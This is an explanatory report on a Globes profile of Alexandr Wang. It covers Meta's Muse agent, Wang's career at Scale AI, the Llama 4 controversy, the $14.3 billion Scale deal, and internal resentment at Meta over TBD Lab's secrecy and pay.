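# The Globes profile of Alexandr Wang, the billionaire behind Meta's Muse agent (October 2026)

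## What did Globes publish, and what does it claim?

On 10 October 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes published *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* ("The hipster billionaire behind Meta's successful AI agent"), a profile of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. It covers Wang's part in the early success of Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. The article is a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal feature and carries the byline of the Journal's Meghan Bobrowsky. Globes has a standing section for Journal pieces.

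The article went online at 19:36 Israeli time and is 1,227 words long, according to the page's own data. It has two headlines. The "hipster" one appears in browser tabs and shared links, while the one at the top of the article reads roughly "The meme-loving billionaire with the mullet behind Meta's successful AI app". In both, Globes treats Muse's success as given and credits one man for it.

In a one-sentence summary under the headline, Globes claims that Wang quickly took Muse to the top of the rankings and brought Meta back into the AI race, even if he caused resentment among the company's employees.

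The following description is based on the headlines, byline and summary in Globes and on Sing Tao's (星島日報) *留鯔魚頭、愛迷因的汪滔 助MetaAI應用暴紅* (2026), a short Chinese-language account of the Journal's reporting published on 3 October, a week before the Hebrew version. Sing Tao credits the Journal but does not name the reporter or the feature. It is almost certainly describing the same feature, because its headline is also about a man with a mullet and a love of memes whose AI app has taken off.

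### Wang, Meta's AI division and Muse

Wang co-founded Scale AI, a company that pays people to label and write the examples from which AI models learn. He is 29, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). According to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, he joined in June 2025 as the company's first chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Meta set up MSL that summer to build its most advanced AI. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outdoes people at almost everything. Meta prefers "personal superintelligence", by which it means AI that helps each person with their own goals.

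Muse is the product with which Meta hopes to start on that. It is an AI agent, a term on which much of the profile's case depends. A chatbot answers questions and finds information, while an agent can also take actions. Ortutay (2026) illustrates the difference with email in an Associated Press report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot helps to draft the message, while an agent could in theory read what a colleague sent, work out what its user would want to reply, and send the reply. Meta said in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that Muse could book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that it would ask before sending an email or buying anything.

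The name Muse is confusing because Meta uses it for several things. Muse Spark is a model, a trained neural network that generates words or commands in response to instructions. Muse is the system Meta built around that model, consisting of an app, a private cloud computer for each user's agent, a browser, a memory of past conversations and a set of permissions. At launch, Meta said that Muse Spark powered Muse.

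Reporters sometimes confused Muse, the personal agent, with Muse Spark, the model. On launch day Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, mistakenly called Muse "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) correctly described it as an agent built on the latest models developed under Wang. "Muse" alone refers to the personal agent, and the other products in the family add a second word to the name. Muse Image and Muse Glimmer are also models, Muse Code is a separate agent for programmers, and Muse Wonder is a stronger model that Meta released two days after the profile came out.

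Judging the profile requires distinguishing the agent from the model it runs on. People download Muse, so its place in the app charts is evidence about the agent. Industry arguments over who is ahead in AI are mostly about models. A company can have a popular app that runs on a mediocre model, or an excellent model that few members of the public use.

### The three claims

The first claim in the Globes summary, that Wang took Muse to the top of the charts, is the easiest to check. Sing Tao identifies the chart as Apple's App Store ranking and says Muse had been number one there for two weeks running. The Hebrew phrase in Globes means only "ranking tables", which could also mean the leaderboards researchers use to compare AI models. Sing Tao adds that the app's success had lifted Meta's share price by almost 20%. Both figures appear in its opening paragraph, before it first mentions the Journal,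 so they may or may not come from Bobrowsky's feature.

The claim that Wang brought Meta back into the AI race is looser, and it assumes that Meta had fallen out. There were grounds for thinking it had. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the newest of its Llama models, which outside developers could download and run. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that critics then alleged the model's training data contained answers to the tests developers use to compare models. Meta reorganised its AI work, hired Wang and released Muse Spark a year after Llama 4.

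Accounts differ on what Meta's comeback consists of. Sing Tao reports that the early Muse Spark fell short of the best models, and that the breakthrough came later with Muse, after intensive work by Wang and his team. By that account, the comeback began with a consumer product. Wang has gone further, claiming that the models had caught up too. When Meta released an update called Muse Spark 1.3 six days before Muse, he told Axios that it was "very competitive with frontier models", meaning the best models from any company (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). He is not a neutral judge of that, and someone could accept that Muse was a hit but reject his view of the model.

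The two newspapers differ on the remaining claim, which is about resentment. Globes says Wang himself aroused it. Sing Tao attributes the anger to the circumstances of TBD Lab, a research team that Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put together after Wang arrived. The team worked in great secrecy in its own area beside Zuckerberg's office, and some of its members had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Sing Tao, other employees objected strongly for a time. The Globes summary does not address whether the grievance was with Wang, Zuckerberg or the pay.

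The two reports also differ over credit. The Globes summary makes Wang the subject of every claim, saying that he lifted the app, restored the company and upset the staff. Sing Tao's headline says he helped the app take off, and its text attributes the work to Wang, Zuckerberg and the team. Headlines have little room for shared credit, so the choice of verb is only weak evidence of who was responsible. Still, each Globes claim includes both an event and a cause, and Muse could have topped the chart without Wang being the main reason.

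### What Sing Tao adds

Much of Sing Tao's short article is a portrait of Wang that explains the word "hipster". He dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wears meme T-shirts and Crocs, and has a million followers on social media. He is the first of Meta's top executives to come from Generation Z, roughly those born from the late 1990s on. The article presents him as bringing a younger generation's online language to an ageing company. He promoted Muse on X with a stream of memes, some funny and some contentious, about its mascot, Jolly.

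The end of the article is more guarded than Globes's headlines or summary. Meta is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, and its investors are impatient for a return. OpenAI and Google keep releasing competing products. Muse has also faced questions about privacy and security since its launch, which is awkward for an agent that asks for access to people's email. Sing Tao acknowledges that Wang created great excitement around Muse but says he and Zuckerberg still have to hold on to their lead.

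On 23 September, before the profile ran, Globes reporter Assaf Gilad (גלעד) asked in *מטא מציגה עוזר אישי. האם הוא שווה את הזינוק במניה?* (2026) whether a personal assistant justified the jump in Meta's shares. Muse had millions of downloads by then, but experts in the article warned that the financial model was unclear and that revenue from the product might be a long way off. So when Globes called Muse "successful" in October, its own reporting supported the word as a description of the product's popularity but not of its business.

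### When the profile appeared

The dates limit what the profile can show. If the Journal's feature was out by 3 October, Bobrowsky finished it less than four weeks after Muse's launch, and a month of downloads cannot show whether people keep using an app. The Hebrew version came a week later, when Muse Wonder was still unreleased, so any judgement in it about Meta's place in the race concerns a company whose best public models were still the Muse Spark series.

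The main events, before and after, run as follows.

- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 and meets the accusations about its training data.
- June 2025: Meta agrees to put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, and Wang moves to Meta, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal*. Sing Tao rounds the sum to $14 billion. The money buys 49 percent of the company.
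- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg reorganises Meta's AI work and forms MSL, a step that Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, covered the same day.
- 8 April 2026: Meta unveils Muse Spark. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending on AI.
- 9 July 2026: an upgrade follows with Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), in the same week as Muse Image.
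- 5 August 2026: the programmer Simon Willison notes the arrival of Meta's coding agent and another update to the model, in Willison (2026), *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes a long essay that imagines a capable personal agent for everyone. Meta releases Muse Glimmer at about the same time, the occasion for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).
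- 2 September 2026: Muse Spark 1.3 comes out.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches Muse in the United States, for adults only.
- 3 October 2026: Sing Tao reports the Journal's account of Wang.
- 10 October 2026: Globes publishes the profile.
- 12 October 2026: Meta releases its stronger model. In Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company says that the model will "soon" power parts of Muse, with paying subscribers first in line.
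- 22 October 2026: more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).
- 24 November 2026: Muse reaches Britain, on phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local shops and travel services, as Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*.

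## Who is Alexandr Wang, and how did he come to run AI at Meta?

For nine years Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared training material for other firms' AI models. Then Mark Zuckerberg hired him to run a laboratory that trains models, which Wang had never done. The choice makes more sense given what Scale AI did for its customers and how badly Meta's models were doing by the spring of 2025.

### Los Alamos, Quora and MIT

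Wang, born in January 1997, grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, beside the laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs. His parents, who had emigrated from China, worked at the laboratory as physicists. They left the second "e" out of his first name so that it would have eight letters, because eight is a lucky number in Chinese culture, according to The Star's *Scale AI's Wang brings to Meta knowledge of what everyone else is doing* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg profile. Both of his older brothers have doctorates.

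Wang took up competitive mathematics in sixth grade because he heard that winning MATHCOUNTS, an American school contest, could get him a free trip to Disney, according to Li Jinlin (李觐麟) (2026) in a Chinese feature, *两次逆势下注，汪滔真能接扎克伯格的班？* ("Two bets against the tide: can Wang really succeed Zuckerberg?"). He went on to the training programme for the US mathematical olympiad team, the national physics team and the finals of the US computing olympiad.

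Wang finished school early and moved to Silicon Valley to work as an engineer, first at Addepar, a wealth-management software company, and then at Quora, a question-and-answer site. Li writes that by 17 Wang was managing systems that handled hundreds of millions of requests a day. He entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 18, took graduate-level computing courses in his first semester and left after a year. He told his parents he would go back, which he later called "a little white lie".

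### Founding Scale AI with Lucy Guo

Wang had met Lucy Guo, a product designer, at Quora. She had left Carnegie Mellon University on a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip college and build something. In 2016 the two applied to Y Combinator, which invests small sums in new companies and coaches their founders. They proposed an app for booking doctors' appointments. Jessica Livingston, one of the partners who interviewed them, wrote that Wang "may be arrogant or brilliant". She leaned towards arrogant, but thought the pair worth funding.

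The Star reports that Wang and Guo gave up the doctor idea within a few weeks, while Jared Friedman, the partner who advised them, remembers them spending most of the summer working out what to build. His recollection appears in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people close to Wang. Earlier that year, an AI program had beaten the world's best human player at the board game Go. Wang and Guo decided that many more companies would soon want to train AI, and that all of them would need data.

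Li says the AI industry was competing over algorithms and regarded labelling as repetitive manual work. Wang bet that selling labelled data to AI companies would pay better than competing with them.

The founders fell out within two years. Guo had recruited Wang and was the first chief executive, but Wang took over the role, and she left in 2018, keeping her shares. The Star reports that Wang fired her after a dispute, but a source told Goldman and Garfinkle that each was unhappy with how the other did their job, and that the board sided with Wang. Guo told Goldman and Garfinkle that she had agreed to let Wang be chief executive and had not cared about titles. Li reports that Guo thought Wang had failed to fix problems with paying contractors.

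### How data labelling works

A self-driving car has to recognise what its cameras see, and nobody can write rules that cover every shape a pedestrian might take, so engineers train a neural network on many pictures that people have already labelled. A carmaker would send Scale footage from its test cars. A contractor, perhaps in the Philippines, would draw a box around each object in a frame and label it as, for example, a vehicle, sign or pedestrian. During training, the network guesses what each object is, and software compares the guess with the contractor's label and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to make the same error less likely. After enough corrections, the network can classify objects in footage that no one has labelled.

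Goldman and Garfinkle give the example of a plastic bag blowing across the road. A car can drive through the bag, but from some angles and distances it might look like a person. The network can learn the difference only if labellers have correctly marked many examples of both, and it reproduces their mistakes if they are careless.

Chatbots need another kind of labelling, because most questions have no single right answer. Suppose someone asks how to get a landlord to fix a boiler. A model trained only on text from the internet might continue with more questions, as a forum page would. So a contractor writes a good reply, and developers train the model to imitate thousands of replies like it. Next, the model generates two replies to the same question, and a contractor picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer.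 They then adjust the chatbot until the second model gives its replies high scores.

This last procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Scale ran some of the earliest experiments with it in 2019, alongside an OpenAI team whose members later founded Anthropic. Much of Scale's later work for AI developers was of this kind. The company also tested finished models and recruited people with degrees and professional experience to write answers that casual workers could not.

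Scale therefore worked closely with model training but did not train models itself. "We're not out there developing a leading large language model," Wang told Fortune in 2024. He presented the company as a neutral supplier to every laboratory. Such a supplier sees what each laboratory orders, which is a clue to what the laboratory is trying to improve. This helps explain why Wang could be valuable to a company that builds models, even though he had not built any as Scale's chief executive.

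### Customers, valuations and Wang's wealth

Scale's first big customers were companies working on self-driving cars, including Cruise and Tesla. Meta, then called Facebook, began buying data in 2019. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the US government followed. The Star reports a $90 million contract with the Defense Department in 2020 and a 2022 purchase agreement worth up to $250 million that opened Scale's technology to all federal agencies.

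Wang did much of the selling. A former manager recalled daily two-hour meetings in which staff reviewed every account. In Washington he talked about competition with China, and the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the AI war. But in November 2026 Wang warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or wipe it out, and backed a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

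Zuckerberg was not the first to consider putting Wang, who was already well connected, in charge of a leading AI laboratory. In November 2023, Wang and Nat Friedman, an early investor in Scale, had just hosted AI executives and Pentagon officials at a retreat in Utah when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Goldman and Garfinkle report that both hosts were approached within 48 hours about running OpenAI in the interim, and that both declined.

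Wang's fortune came from his shares in Scale. In 2021 investors valued the company at $7.3 billion, so his stake of about 15 percent was worth just under $1.1 billion. That made him, at 24, the world's youngest self-made billionaire. Later estimates of his wealth follow the company's valuation.

| Date | Value of Scale AI | What set the price | Estimates of Wang's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | over $1 billion | $100 million from the investment firm Founders Fund | |
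| 2021 | $7.3 billion | a funding round | about $1 billion |
| May 2024 | $13.8 billion | a $1 billion round that included Amazon and Meta | |
| Spring 2025 | $25 billion | an offer to buy existing shares | $3.6 billion |
| June 2025 | about $29 billion | Meta's investment | over $5 billion from the deal |

These are estimates of what private shares would sell for, and the last two are compatible. The $3.6 billion figure that Paoli still gave in the week of the Meta deal matches an estimate Forbes published in April. The higher figure is Bloomberg's calculation of the cash and equity Wang had in the transaction.

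### Pay and conditions for labellers

Scale recruited many of the people who drew the boxes through a subsidiary called Remotasks, which had about 240,000 registered contractors, concentrated in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Li cites investigations that found they earned $1 to $3 an hour, generally without a pension, health insurance or a long-term contract. One worker in the Philippines told Amnesty International of working ten to twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for about $8 a day, which works out to 67 to 80 cents an hour. In 2022 researchers at Oxford University found that the platform met only two of ten standards for fair work.

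Some contractors also had to sift through disturbing material and said it had caused them psychological trauma. The US Department of Labor began investigating in 2024 whether Scale was paying and classifying workers lawfully, and closed the investigation in May 2025. Two labour lawsuits were still pending when Wang left. A lawyer whose firm brought them estimated the contract workforce at roughly 60,000. This may differ from the Remotasks figure because many people register on such platforms and do little work.

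Wang had defended Scale's record in 2019, telling Bloomberg that its contractors earned good pay, "in the 60th to 70th percentile of wages in their geography". He said this before most of the complaints were published, and it does not address the ones about trauma. The claim is also hard to check without knowing which workers and places he meant. Even if it was true on average, some workers could have earned far less, because Scale paid per completed task and some tasks paid more than others.

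### Llama 4 and the 44-minute call

Meta's Llama models had been successful, but they kept falling behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was supposed to close the gap. Besides the accusations about test answers, Meta faced complaints that it had rushed the release and disclosed too little about the model. Llama 4 also compared poorly with free models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta called the accusation that it had gamed the tests "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the model's uneven performance.

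A Meta insider later gave the newsletter Big Technology a technical explanation. Other laboratories had kept up exploratory research that Meta lacked when it built Llama 4. Meta was therefore behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that saves computing power by using only part of the network for each piece of text. The insider also said that the public disappointment led Zuckerberg to make AI the foundation of the whole company, rather than one of its several bets.

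Staff losses added to Meta's problems. By June 2025, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the original Llama paper had left for competitors. That September, Zuckerberg said in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that he had concluded Meta was not on course to reach the frontier and should "take a step back and build a new lab".

Zuckerberg already knew Wang. Friends had introduced them, though Li reports that a year passed before they met, and Meta was a customer of Scale and a small shareholder. After Llama 4, Zuckerberg began asking Wang for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg sent him a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Witman, citing a podcast interview the two men gave in October 2026, writes that the call lasted about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and that two days later Wang sent a long memo setting out what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

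The memo began with talent density, the idea that a small group of almost entirely exceptional people will do better than a large group of mixed ability. On that view, Meta needed fewer and better AI researchers, working closely together. Wang also told Zuckerberg to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with where the Llama team and its methods were heading, and was prepared to rebuild the team instead of trying to repair what Meta had.

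Wang says he told Zuckerberg before the deal that very capable AI would take over the things people have to do and leave them more time for things they want to do, such as following friends and hobbies. Meta's apps already served those interests, so he thought the company could gain a great deal. He described this pitch to the podcaster David Senra in an interview that appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026).

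Both men come off well in the story of the call and the memo, and they told it together just as Meta was releasing its strongest model yet. But part of it was reported before anyone knew how things would turn out. In June 2025 a source familiar with the negotiations told Goldman and Garfinkle that Zuckerberg had got in touch in April and wanted to work more closely together. At about the same time, Meta also held talks about buying the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Wang's memo may have persuaded Zuckerberg, but he was already looking for a way to start again.

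### The $14.3 billion deal

Zuckerberg invited Wang to his houses in Palo Alto and at Lake Tahoe, and asked him to join Meta. Wang resisted at first, saying that if he left, Scale's investors would have to receive something worthwhile immediately. The two negotiated on and off through May, and Zuckerberg's offer rose from a $5 billion investment to $14.3 billion.

Meta announced the agreement on 12 June 2025. Wang told Senra in an interview that the first call came five or six weeks earlier, which would date it to early May. The accounts of contact in April place it slightly earlier. Perhaps Zuckerberg first approached Wang before the call, or perhaps Wang was rounding. Either way, the talks moved quickly for such a large sum.

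Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, which implies a value of about $29.2 billion for the whole company, more than twice its valuation a year earlier. Meta's shares carried no votes, though Meta might be able to convert them later. Wang stepped down as chief executive but kept a seat on Scale's board. Guo received $750 million, seven years after leaving the company.

The agreement also gave Wang a reason to stay at Meta. If he left, Meta's shares in Scale would convert at a rate of 1.5, according to Goldman and Garfinkle's source. For example, if Scale had 100 shares and Meta held 49, Meta would then have 73.5 of 124.5 shares, or about 59 percent of the company. Everyone else's stake would shrink, including Wang's. Meta separately promised to buy at least $500 million of data from Scale in each of the next five years. That annual minimum is more than half of Scale's total 2024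 revenue of about $870 million.

Competition law is the usual explanation for why Meta did not buy the company outright. The US Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and DeepLearning.AI made this connection in *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. A full takeover would have drawn much heavier scrutiny, according to Sacra's investor research report *Meta's acquihire-style Scale deal avoids scrutiny*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already hired the leaders of AI start-ups through investments or licences that stopped short of acquisition. The explanation fits the facts, but it comes from outside observers, and Meta has not confirmed it.

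Scale also had a commercial reason to remain a separate company, because it could not otherwise hope to keep selling to Meta's competitors. It said it would stay independent and would not favour any customer's models.

Hiring Wang alone might still have cost less than $14.3 billion, and some observers thought Zuckerberg wanted Scale's data, or wanted to keep it from others. Bloomberg's reporters thought the deal might hurt competitors, who would have to keep paying a business that Meta half owned or lose time looking for another supplier. Ryan Kolln, who runs the rival labelling company Appen, doubted this because AI developers benefit from buying varied data from several suppliers. An investor told the Financial Times that the stake was "basically incidental" and that the prize was Wang, whom Zuckerberg saw as a "wartime CEO", according to MoneyWeek's *Alexandr Wang: the AI wunderkind who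 takes his seat at Meta* (2025). The terms mostly support that investor's view. Meta secured a penalty clause tied to Wang's departure but accepted shares without votes. It also took only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

### Scale AI after Wang

The day after the announcement, many employees at Scale's San Francisco headquarters assumed Wang had already left. They applauded when he walked down the stairs to address them, and he told Forbes he had teared up (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). In his farewell memo, quoted in OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*, he described his departure as the downside of the opportunity.

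Within days of the deal, Google was reportedly planning to cut ties with Scale. Bloomberg wrote that week that OpenAI intended to stay, but by 22 June Goldman and Garfinkle were citing reports that it, too, planned to leave. AI labs had reason to be wary of sending Scale their training plans, since Meta, a competitor, now owned about half the company and employed its founder. Scale laid off staff in July, blaming overhiring and changes in the market, and said it was not profitable.

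Jason Droege, Scale's strategy chief and a former Uber executive, took over as interim head. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he insisted Scale was still growing and said it was moving beyond labelling into finished AI applications, especially for governments. In July 2026 the company hired a permanent chief executive, Francis deSouza, who had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. DeSouza said the applications would add to the labelling, not replace it. The shift makes sense because Scale can no longer offer AI laboratories neutrality, and a ministry or an insurer buying software has much less reason to care who owns its shares.

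### The case against Wang, and why Zuckerberg chose him

In its announcement, Scale said only that Wang would work on superintelligence at Meta, and early reports described a team of about 50. But on 30 June, in a memo reposted as *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*, Zuckerberg put him in charge of nearly all of Meta's AI work, including the product teams, the long-established research group FAIR and a new laboratory for the next generation of models.

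Many people in the field thought the appointment was strange. Other technology companies had paid enormous sums for researchers with doctorates who had built leading models, but Wang had no doctorate and had not built a leading model. Fortune (2025) called the plan "far from a slam dunk". When Goldman and Garfinkle asked whether Meta's researchers would accept him as their leader, one researcher answered "Nope" and described him as a businessman without a strong record of working with AI models. A former member of FAIR predicted that the researchers would not accept him easily.

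Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's former chief AI scientist, was harsher. Li quotes him as saying that Wang had no research experience and did not understand how research is done or what researchers want. LeCun was hardly detached, since Zuckerberg had put LeCun's research group under Wang, but he also knew far more than most critics about running such a group.

A former Scale manager said that people forget how technically capable Wang is and that he was "not just a salesperson", though Wang's defenders did not claim that he was a scientist. He had spent years discussing training data in detail with the teams that built the best models. That experience is useful, but it does not teach anyone how to choose a network's design or what to do when a training run costing many millions of dollars goes wrong.

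Wang largely concedes the point. He told Senra that he was neither an AI researcher nor a product designer and could not do the lab's essential work himself, according to IT之家's *Scale AI创始人汪滔谈创业管理* (2026). At Scale he had tried to control every decision until he became the bottleneck. At Meta he saw his job as recruiting the best people in each speciality and giving them the conditions to work well.

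That was close to what Zuckerberg wanted. He has said he had long considered Wang the sharpest entrepreneur of his generation, and that he needed someone who could identify the best researchers and persuade them to leave their labs. Wang had been cultivating those people for years. One close contact told Bloomberg that he kept in touch with junior staff as well as their bosses, and knew what they were working on and what they would rather be doing. Dan Levine, an early investor in Scale, said very few companies besides Scale and the chip maker Nvidia had deep relationships with every top AI research team. As an investor, Levine had an interest in promoting Scale, but its customer list supports his claim.

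Zuckerberg and the critics therefore disagreed more about what the job required than about Wang's abilities. Wang's inexperience was a serious weakness if the head of an AI laboratory mainly has to judge research, choosing between designs and stopping experiments that will not work, but it mattered less if the head mainly has to recruit people who can make those judgements and let them do so. LeCun's complaint that Wang did not understand what researchers want was potentially the most damaging, because recruiting them also depends on knowing what they want.

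## Why did Meta employees resent Wang's team?

Most complaints were about what Zuckerberg gave the team: a closed area around his own office, enormous pay and a lot of computing power, in a year when Meta was cutting jobs elsewhere. Others were about Wang himself, especially his inexperience and how he described his team's work. The fullest account of his first year is the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, which Ars Technica also ran in June 2026 as *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*. It relies on interviews with current and former employees and associates of Wang, nearly all unnamed.

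### How Meta organised the division

Before Wang arrived, FAIR had made the first Llama model and a product organisation called GenAI had made all the later ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. On 27 May 2025, about two weeks before the Scale deal, Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, reorganised the AI work that was not pure research. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Connor Hayes would run AI products, while Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would run AGI Foundations, the unit responsible for Llama.

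That arrangement lasted less than three months. *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta's AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025) described how Zuckerberg formed MSL at the end of June and brought in two well-known entrepreneurs to work with Wang. Nat Friedman, the early Scale investor, had been chief executive of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Daniel Gross had run Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Meta had considered buying.

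In August Wang led another reorganisation, which closed at least one existing team (Fortune, 2025). It split MSL into four parts. TBD Lab would build the leading models, Friedman's group would put them into Meta's apps, and the other two would handle infrastructure and long-term research. Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025), in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, counted this as Meta's fourth AI overhaul in six months. Mimansa Jaiswal, a Meta research scientist, joked on X, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed."

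Some established leaders lost authority. Al-Dahle, who had led the Llama work, was not chosen to lead any of the four teams. Cox kept his title but no longer oversaw generative AI, because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Meta said that Cox was still "heavily involved" in its broader AI work, including the systems that recommend posts.

TBD stands for "to be determined". The lab is beside Zuckerberg's office at the centre of Meta's Menlo Park headquarters, surrounded by glass panels and sequoia trees, according to the New York Times report *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025). The journalist Alex Heath wrote in Sources that he saw Wang, Friedman, Gross and a couple of dozen researchers when he walked through in September 2025. By June 2026 the lab had about 100 researchers, and the Financial Times reported that Wang and Zuckerberg both had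 offices inside.

### How Wang says he manages

Wang told David Senra that more than 200 researchers report to him directly, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese version of the interview, *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026). Most managers have perhaps ten direct reports. TBD Lab was half that size in June, so either it had grown or Wang was counting researchers elsewhere in MSL.

He compares research to digging for diamonds rather than building a skyscraper. A builder can plan the work in advance and knows roughly what another crew will add. Someone digging for diamonds finds nothing in most places, but one lucky find can pay for all the digging. If research is like that, a detailed schedule helps little, and good instincts about where to dig matter a great deal.

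Zuckerberg made much the same case to Heath. He called building a model a "group science project" that needs the smallest group that can keep the whole thing in their heads. He wanted few layers of management because people's technical skills fade once they become managers. He set no deadlines because the researchers would push themselves hard enough. Later, on the podcast No Priors, he said progress takes only a dozen or a couple of dozen very strong people, according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*.

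Nobody can closely supervise 200 people, so Wang's researchers must largely direct themselves. This may suit people who have already built leading models. But there are few managers between Wang and the researchers to settle arguments or deal with the rest of Meta, and Wang had never managed teams inside a very large company. People familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues in August 2025 that his style had "chafed with some". Critics inside Meta were still calling it frenetic in June 2026.

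Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former vice-president of AI research at Meta, defended Wang. "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen," he told the Financial Times, adding that TBD Lab had done an impressive amount in a short time. Insiders also described the lab's culture as informal, with regular happy hours over boba tea.

### Secrecy and credit

Most Meta employees lacked the special badge needed to enter the lab, and people from other teams occasionally tried to sneak in. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Tan that Zuckerberg wanted to protect the group from the company's bureaucracy. Secrecy is also useful in a lab full of people who recently worked for competitors and might do so again. Wang himself said little in public. In May 2026, eleven months after he joined, he gave what Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And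 Life With Zuck* (2026) billed as his first interview about Muse Spark and his year at Meta.

Despite the separation, some recruits were annoyed by bureaucracy and by having to compete for computing power that Meta had promised them, a former insider told Murphy and colleagues. Meta replied that it believed TBD Lab had more computing power per researcher than any other group in the industry.

After Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Wang suggested that his team had developed it "from scratch". This irritated people who thought he was denying the Llama team credit. People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that it used some code and datasets associated with Llama 4, and that an attempt to write entirely new training code had run into difficulties.

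The two accounts may be compatible. AI researchers often say "from scratch" when they train a network from random starting values instead of adapting a finished model, which they can do with old code and data. But colleagues who had written the code could reasonably take the phrase to mean that their work had contributed nothing. Zuckerberg had already taken the flagship project away from them. One of TBD Lab's first moves was to stop working to publicly release Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had performed worse than Meta hoped.

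### Pay

In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple, often in person. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a podcast that Zuckerberg had hand-delivered soup, and Roytburg (2025) described this as a shift in the recruiting contest, which had earlier centred on $100 million signing bonuses. Goldman wrote that some pay packages were rumoured to exceed $100 million. The largest reported for a named recruit was $200 million over four years, for Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's foundation models.

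Meta has not published these packages. Zuckerberg said the reported numbers "aren't accurate by themselves", but he also described a very hot market in which every lab wants the same few researchers. Siegler took this as confirmation that the reports were at least roughly right.

Zuckerberg defended the pay by telling The Information in July 2025 that it was small next to the cost of data centres. The figures support his claim. Pang's reported package is worth $50 million a year. If all 100 or so researchers in TBD Lab earned that much, which is very unlikely, their pay would total $5 billion a year, about 7 percent of the $72.2 billion that Witman gives for Meta's capital spending in 2025.

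That is a better answer for shareholders than for colleagues, who are more likely to compare a researcher's pay with their own than with the price of a data centre. In July 2026 an unnamed employee said that the only people doing well at Meta were those with the highest pay and the closest ties to AI development, according to 杨, in *Meta内部“K型分裂”加剧* ("Meta's internal 'K-shaped split' deepens"). Another said that everyone except the executives was unhappy. Meta had offered some of its AI staff up to $500,000 in extra shares just to stay, while median pay at the company had fallen even as profits grew.

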